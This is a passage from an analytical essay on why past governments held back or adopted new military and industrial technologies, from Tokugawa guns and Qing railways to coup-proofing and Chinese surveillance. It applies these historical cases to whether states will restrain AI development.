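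No European state managed this. Hui argues that European rulers long relied on loans, mercenaries and the sale of public offices to wage war, which weakened their governments and limited what they could conquer. France came closest after its revolution, when it could raise enormous armies. Its enemies copied some of its methods, but they also needed a series of coalitions to finally defeat Napoleon in 1815.

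This record is evidence against the idea that fear makes every state match its strongest rival. Many states tried and failed, and others relied on allies. But falling behind can still be dangerous, since Qin's rivals lost their independence. Nuclear weapons make such conquest much harder today, at least against a state that has them or has an ally willing to use them.

Alliances would also work differently with AI. Three weak states may be stronger than one strong state if they combine their armies, but combining three weak models doesn't make a strong one. Countries can pool chips and researchers, but by Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, all the countries outside the United States and China together had less computing power than China alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match either leader, but argues that middle powers can still preserve real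 choices about technology by working together.

Joining one superpower is the easier course for middle powers. Chatham House describes a scenario in which they commit fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Fewer independent governments would then need to consent to an agreement on restraint. But the superpower could also use such offers to draw countries one at a time out of any coalition that might restrain it, as Qin did with separate peace terms.

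Forethought, a research organisation, also advises middle powers against building their own leading models. It suggests they secure access to other countries' AI while keeping things the leading country would still need or fear, such as factories, chip-making and, for those that have them, nuclear weapons able to survive a first strike. A country that did this could stay out of the race for superintelligence without depending entirely on its ally's goodwill.

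## What rulers did when rivals advanced

A country that stays out of the AI race risks having a stronger rival turn against it. Several past governments took a similar risk by holding back on guns, railways and factories, often because they feared the new technology's effects at home more than the foreign threats they would face without it. Their history is the nearest thing to a test of whether rulers adopt only as much technology as they need to keep control at home.

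### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's lords were fighting each other when Portuguese travellers brought them a new kind of matchlock gun in 1543. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. When Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s, gunners made up about 30 percent of its army. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of the civil wars in 1600, became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and founded a government that lasted until 1868.

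Noel Perrin, a Dartmouth English professor, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that after 1637 the Japanese abandoned firearms and went back to the sword for more than two centuries. He took this as proof that people can control technology, and Kirkus Reviews (1979) described the change as the only time in history that anyone had turned back the clock. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979) gives a more skeptical view of Perrin's conclusion, because Japan was a feudal society that had closed itself to foreigners and was at peace throughout.

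Japanese historians have since rejected the claim that the guns disappeared, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* Villagers used guns to keep boar and deer off their crops, and they often had more than the warriors did. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 firearms, while its warriors owned 200. After a revolt in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back.

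The main thing the Japanese gave up was shooting at each other. A law of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords rarely fired on protesters, and protesters who brought guns used them only for signals. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement between lords and protesters. Villages also supervised their own gun owners, and one village refused to renew a man's permit because it thought him selfish.

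Japan's government did hold back the manufacture and improvement of guns. From 1607 it let the main gunmaking town fill only government-approved orders, and it later paid the gunsmiths there a salary whether or not they made anything, so they wouldn't look for other customers. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made almost 3,900 guns in 1653, but no more than about 500 a year by 1700. In 1721 a Dutch captain gave the shogun a flintlock, by then the usual type of gun in Europe, but Japanese makers stayed with the matchlock. Peace would have reduced demand anyway, but *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the government ended innovation on purpose.

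The shogunate was safer with the lords poorly armed, because more than 200 of them still had their own armies and some of their families had fought against Ieyasu. It could keep them that way because no foreign power seemed likely to invade. Japan's restraint therefore came from a winner who set limits for everyone he had beaten, much as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will do with AI. The limits worked as long as no foreign army threatened Japan.

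Japan's shogunate learned of Britain's victory over China in 1842, and a few advisers urged it to modernise the coastal defences, but it did little until four American warships entered Tokyo Bay in July 1853. It then lifted its ban on building large ships, and by 1855 it had opened a naval school with Dutch instructors. It couldn't afford to rearm the whole country alone, so it had to let the regional lords buy modern weapons too. Satsuma and Choshu, two of the domains it trusted least, used this opportunity to arm themselves well. Choshu's riflemen defeated the shogun's army in 1866, and the two domains led the overthrow of his government in 1868.

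Japan's new rulers industrialised quickly but tried to avoid the same fate. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that they took away the lords' power, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government, and chose a constitution on the Prussian model that kept real power with a small elite. Within 30 years they had built an army and navy that could defeat China.

### Qing China's long peace

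The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, fell behind without a general ban on better weapons. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese armies were roughly a match for European ones from about 1550 to 1700. They copied Portuguese and Dutch cannon, and Chinese forces drove the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662. Andrade thinks Chinese armies kept up because they were almost constantly fighting.

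In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, their last serious rival in Central Asia. For the next 80 years they fought rebels and some border wars but faced no enemy that could threaten the dynasty. European states fought each other repeatedly in those years and learned to make lighter cannon, aim them scientifically and put steam engines in warships. When Britain attacked in 1839 to force open the opium trade, many Chinese soldiers still had matchlock muskets.

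The Qing did not catch up quickly after their defeat in 1842, so a lack of enemies cannot fully explain why they were behind. Some officials experimented with new guns and model steamships, but the dynasty opened its first large modern arsenal, in Shanghai, only in 1865, five years after British and French troops had entered Beijing in a second war. For much of that time the government was also fighting the Taiping rebellion, a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people, and it wanted modern weapons at least as much to fight the rebels as to fight foreigners.

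Fear of losing control probably slowed the response too. The Qing emperors were descended from Manchu conquerors, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this made them insecure and wary of anything that might cause unrest. The emperors kept most foreign businesses in a few ports and away from mines and railways. When a British company opened a short railway near Shanghai in 1876 without permission, the authorities bought it the next year and tore it up. By 1895 China had about 400 km of track, while Japan, a far smaller country, had more than 3,000.

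Japan defeated China that year and took Taiwan. Andrade doubts that backward equipment was the main cause, since China by then had modern battleships bigger than any of Japan's. But China's regional fleets had separate commanders, and most of the southern ships stayed out of the war. The dynasty finally began serious reforms after 1901 and trained a modern army. In October 1911 soldiers of that army began the revolution that ended the dynasty.

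### Railways in Russia and Austria

Tsar Nicholas I of Russia came to the throne in December 1825 and put down a revolt by army officers the same day. His government worried that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would help them move around. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, objected that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". A short line outside St Petersburg opened in 1837 and another reached Moscow in 1851, so Acemoglu and Robinson are wrong to say that Russia built only one line under Nicholas. But when he died in 1855, Russia had only about 1,000 km of railway, less than a tenth as much as Britain.

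Nicholas kept about a million men under arms, more than any other European ruler, and in 1849 his army crushed a revolution in Hungary. He knew his rivals were strong, but he thought he could match them with soldiers alone.

The Crimean War of 1853–56 proved him wrong. Most Russian infantrymen had smoothbore muskets, while many British and French soldiers had rifles that could hit a man several times further away. No railway ran south of Moscow, so carts hauled supplies across hundreds of kilometres of mud to an army fighting on Russian soil. The next tsar, Alexander II, concluded that backwardness had left his country open to attack. He began a large railway programme in 1857 and freed the serfs in 1861, and by 1880 Russia had more than 20,000 km of track.

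Austria's rulers had similar fears but changed course for a different reason. Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and his officials opposed large factories because they thought industrial workers would carry revolutionary ideas. Austria's first steam line opened only in 1837, two years after Francis died. Francis's chief minister, Metternich, stayed in power and kept most of the same policies.

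Francis's policy was justified only as a way to prevent revolution. It slowed Austria's economic growth, and revolution came anyway. In 1848 crowds in Vienna drove Metternich out of office, and the government afterwards ended the peasants' forced labour and promoted industry, though no foreign army had prompted it to do so.

The government of Prussia, Austria's main rival in Germany, was also suspicious of railways at first and feared that factories would spread socialism. But according to a historian quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, it made an exception for industry that was useful to the army. When the two countries went to war in 1866, Prussia could send troops to the front on five railway lines and Austria on one. Prussia won in seven weeks. A ruler who fears a technology can therefore hold back its civilian uses and still develop its military ones. That would be harder with AI, because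 armies and companies use many of the same models.

### Rulers who weakened their own armies

Some rulers have deliberately weakened their own armies, because the force that protects them from foreigners is also the one most able to remove them. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge studies four practices that determine how well an army fights, which War on the Rocks lists as promotions, training, command and the handling of information. A ruler afraid of a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, discourages large exercises, insists that orders come from the top, and stops commanders from talking to each other. These measures make it hard for officers to fight a war as well as to plot against him.

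Saddam Hussein had organised Iraq's army in this way when he invaded Iran in 1980. According to War on the Rocks, he had serious problems at home but few serious enemies abroad, so the choice made sense until he started a war. His army fought badly for years. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, near Iraq's second city. Saddam then enlarged the Republican Guard, let it train properly and gave his better generals more freedom, and in April 1988 Iraq retook the peninsula in less than two days. Talmadge (2013) argues in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* that the army improved because Saddam had changed his mind about which threats were most dangerous.

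Even a threat to a state's existence may not persuade its ruler to build an effective army. South Vietnam's leaders knew that North Vietnam wanted to conquer them. President Ngo Dinh Diem nevertheless chose officers for their loyalty, split up their commands and held back good units to protect himself from a coup. His fear was justified, since his generals killed him in a coup in 1963. His successors also feared coups, and most of the army never became good enough to stop the North, which won in 1975. Talmadge argues that a ruler deals first with whoever might remove him soonest.

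Sultan Selim III tried to strengthen the Ottoman Empire against Russia, but his own soldiers stopped him. In the 1790s he created new army units modeled on European armies and new taxes to pay for them. The janissaries, the empire's old infantry corps, saw the units as a threat, and in 1807 they joined with religious leaders to depose him. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, serious reform resumed only in 1826, after more defeats, when a later sultan broke the janissaries' power.

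Stalin sacrificed his army's competence but kept building weapons. In 1937 and 1938, while Germany was rearming, he had three of the Soviet Union's five marshals killed, and he dismissed or arrested tens of thousands of officers. By 1941 the Soviet Union still had more than 20,000 tanks, far more than Germany. Coup-proofing is therefore good evidence that a ruler's fear of a coup can outweigh his fear of foreign rivals, but much weaker evidence that rulers will give up advanced weapons.

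Coup-proofing also doesn't weaken every part of an army. Powell (2017) notes that rulers who coup-proof often let their regular forces decline but keep well-armed special units to protect themselves. In data on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, Powell found that heavy coup-proofing made civil war more likely when the risk of a coup was high and made no difference when it was low. He argues that this is because a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send his best units away to fight rebels.

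AI could remove much of the reason for coup-proofing. A ruler whose software reliably spotted plotters could promote able officers, let them train together and send his best troops to the front. Better control at home would lead him to strengthen his army rather than hold back. But he might hesitate to build an army of drones that would obey anyone who stole the passwords.

China may be showing a milder version of Stalin's combination. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, the country's second-highest-ranking general. Beijing cited corruption, and outsiders can't tell how much loyalty had to do with it. Meanwhile, the army has kept buying AI.

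### Surveillance as a customer for AI

Research on facial recognition in China suggests that rulers cannot buy enough AI to secure themselves at home without advancing the technology. This casts doubt on the idea that they will stop once they are secure. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of about 9,000 episodes of unrest with almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition. Weather that would normally bring people out to protest then had less effect where the police had bought more of it.

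The government signed these contracts to keep order, but they also paid for technical progress. The companies that won them produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after their first contract, including products for shops and other private customers, and became more likely to export. One likely reason is that police work gave the companies access to huge collections of video, which they could use to train systems for other buyers.

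The same study offers some support for the opposite view. Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, so a government that had ended unrest might buy less. Facial recognition is also a narrow technology. A general model that writes software and answers questions has hundreds of millions of private customers, so a drop in police demand would do little to slow its development.

Rulers also need increasingly capable AI. Simple software can find forbidden words, but if citizens can ask a model to rewrite a banned article in a thousand ways, the censor needs a model that can recognize the article's meaning in each version. A government could restrict which models its citizens use, but some citizens would get hold of foreign ones.

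Anthropic gives another reason for rulers to want more advanced AI. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and those people can refuse, as many soldiers did in Petrograd in 1917 and in Leipzig in 1989. A ruler who wanted to replace most of his police and soldiers with machines would need AI far more advanced than facial recognition.

### What China wants from AI

China's government has at least four uses for AI, and only one of them is control at home:

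| Aim | Evidence | Would it end if the party felt secure at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Control at home | Censorship, and mass surveillance in the region of Xinjiang | Possibly |
| Economic use | A 2025 plan to put AI into most of the economy | No |
| Military strength | Purchases of AI models to direct groups of drones | Only if foreign threats faded too |
| Technical leadership | A 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 | Probably not |

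The economic aim has the most detailed targets. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, welfare, government and international cooperation. It includes public security but is mostly about productivity and growth. The Communist Party bases much of its claim to rule on rising living standards, so it may also see growth as a form of control.

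Much of the evidence on military use comes from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and so is not a neutral source on them. Its May paper says Chinese strategists see "intelligentization", or building AI into every part of the armed forces, as a way to catch up with the American military and then overtake it. It also says the Chinese army has bought models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. China's defence white papers have used the word "intelligentised" since 2019, so the general aim is clear.

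It is much less clear whether Beijing wants superintelligence. The AI Plus plan aims to spread AI widely, which a country can do with models somewhat behind the best. Anthropic accepts that China could gain an advantage this way even with weaker models. It also says Beijing is highly motivated to lead, and points to the tens of billions of dollars the government has put into AI and chips. The spending is consistent with either goal, since China would need its own chips to run AI across its economy even if it never tried to build the most capable model.

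Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. The Communist Party can overrule them, and in 2020 it stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate from going public days before the planned listing. So far it has regulated the content their models may produce but has not limited how capable the models may become.

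China's leaders plan to put AI into 90 percent of the economy, so they don't seem to want only enough AI to stay in power. They might still block an AI that they thought they couldn't manage, as Francis blocked the railway, but he had no comparable plan to spread railways.

### Democracies also watch their citizens

Democratic governments buy some of the same technology. London's police arrested almost a thousand people using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Police departments and immigration officers in the United States use it too. US intelligence agencies have also collected communications on an enormous scale since the September 2001 attacks.

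Courts and voters have set some limits. San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Since February 2025 the European Union has barred police from using it live in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people or suspects in serious crimes. Like Japan's rules for villagers with guns, these laws restrict what people may do with a technology but let them own it. A developer could follow all of these laws and still train a model of any size.

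An elected government has no natural point at which it has enough AI to secure its rule at home, because its leaders can lose office however well the police are equipped. They are more likely to lose it if the economy does badly, which gives them a reason to welcome AI. Voters who feared AI could push them the other way, a pressure no authoritarian government faces so directly. In either case, demand for more powerful models comes mainly from companies and their customers, so the police could have all the AI they wanted without development slowing down.

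Democracies have neglected their armed forces for long periods when they saw no enemy. In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed forces to plan as though the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. In 1928 it made the rule permanent, so the ten years restarted every day. The government dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria, but didn't begin to rearm seriously until 1934. Britain had disarmed to save money, and its leaders didn't fear their own army. A government can therefore hold back for reasons unrelated to control at home, as long as it sees no threat abroad.

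### How far the cases carry over to AI

Most of the long pauses happened because threats were remote. Japan, China and Korea fought no major war with one another between 1637 and 1894. For most of that time, all three relied on old weapons, though no treaty required it. This is the closest real states have come to the standstill in Orwell's novel. The pause ended because Britain, the United States and other outsiders had kept improving their weapons.

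Restraint usually ended after a shock, and the governments then varied greatly in how fast they responded:

| Government | Shock | First large response | Next serious challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | Defeat by Britain, 1842 | Shanghai arsenal, 1865 | Second war with Britain, 1856–60: lost |
| Austria | Revolution, 1848 | End of forced labour, 1848 | War with France, 1859: lost |
| Tokugawa Japan | American warships, 1853 | Naval school, 1855 | Revolt by Choshu and others, 1866–68: lost |
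| Russia | Defeat in the Crimea, 1856 | Railway programme, 1857 | War with the Ottomans, 1877–78: won |
| Iraq | Loss of Faw, 1986 | Larger Republican Guard, 1986 | Battle for Faw, 1988: won |

The four older governments each had more than a decade between the shock and the next serious challenge, and three of them still lost. A government surprised by a rival's AI might have only months. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, a protection the Qing never had, so either could probably survive a mistake of this kind.

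Many of these rulers may have judged their own interests correctly. Suppose the chance that a dangerous foreign rival appears is 1 percent a year. A ruler who holds back has an 82 percent chance of getting through a 20-year reign without meeting one, but a dynasty that holds back for 200 years has only a 13 percent chance. Each ruler can therefore benefit from neglect that eventually ruins the state. If AI raised the yearly chance to 5 percent, a ruler would have only a 36 percent chance of getting through a 20-year reign safely.

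Their fear of change was also reasonable. The lords whom the shogun allowed to rearm overthrew him, and the army the Qing had modernised turned against them. Factory workers were at the centre of Russia's revolutions in 1905 and 1917. Rulers who know this history might conclude that they should delay a dangerous technology as long as possible, or adopt it early under tight control, as Japan did after 1868.

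These cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they aren't independent. Britain and France appear in several, and Japan's government was reacting partly to what had happened to China. The cases are also famous because they ended badly. Rulers who ignored a new weapon and never suffered for it probably appear in few histories, so the record may make holding back look more dangerous than it usually was.

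Hindsight also makes the link between quiet borders and long restraint look stronger than it was, because it is easy to judge how serious a threat was by whether an attack followed. Nicholas I had powerful neighbours throughout his reign, but historians would probably call his policy prudent if the Crimean War had never happened.
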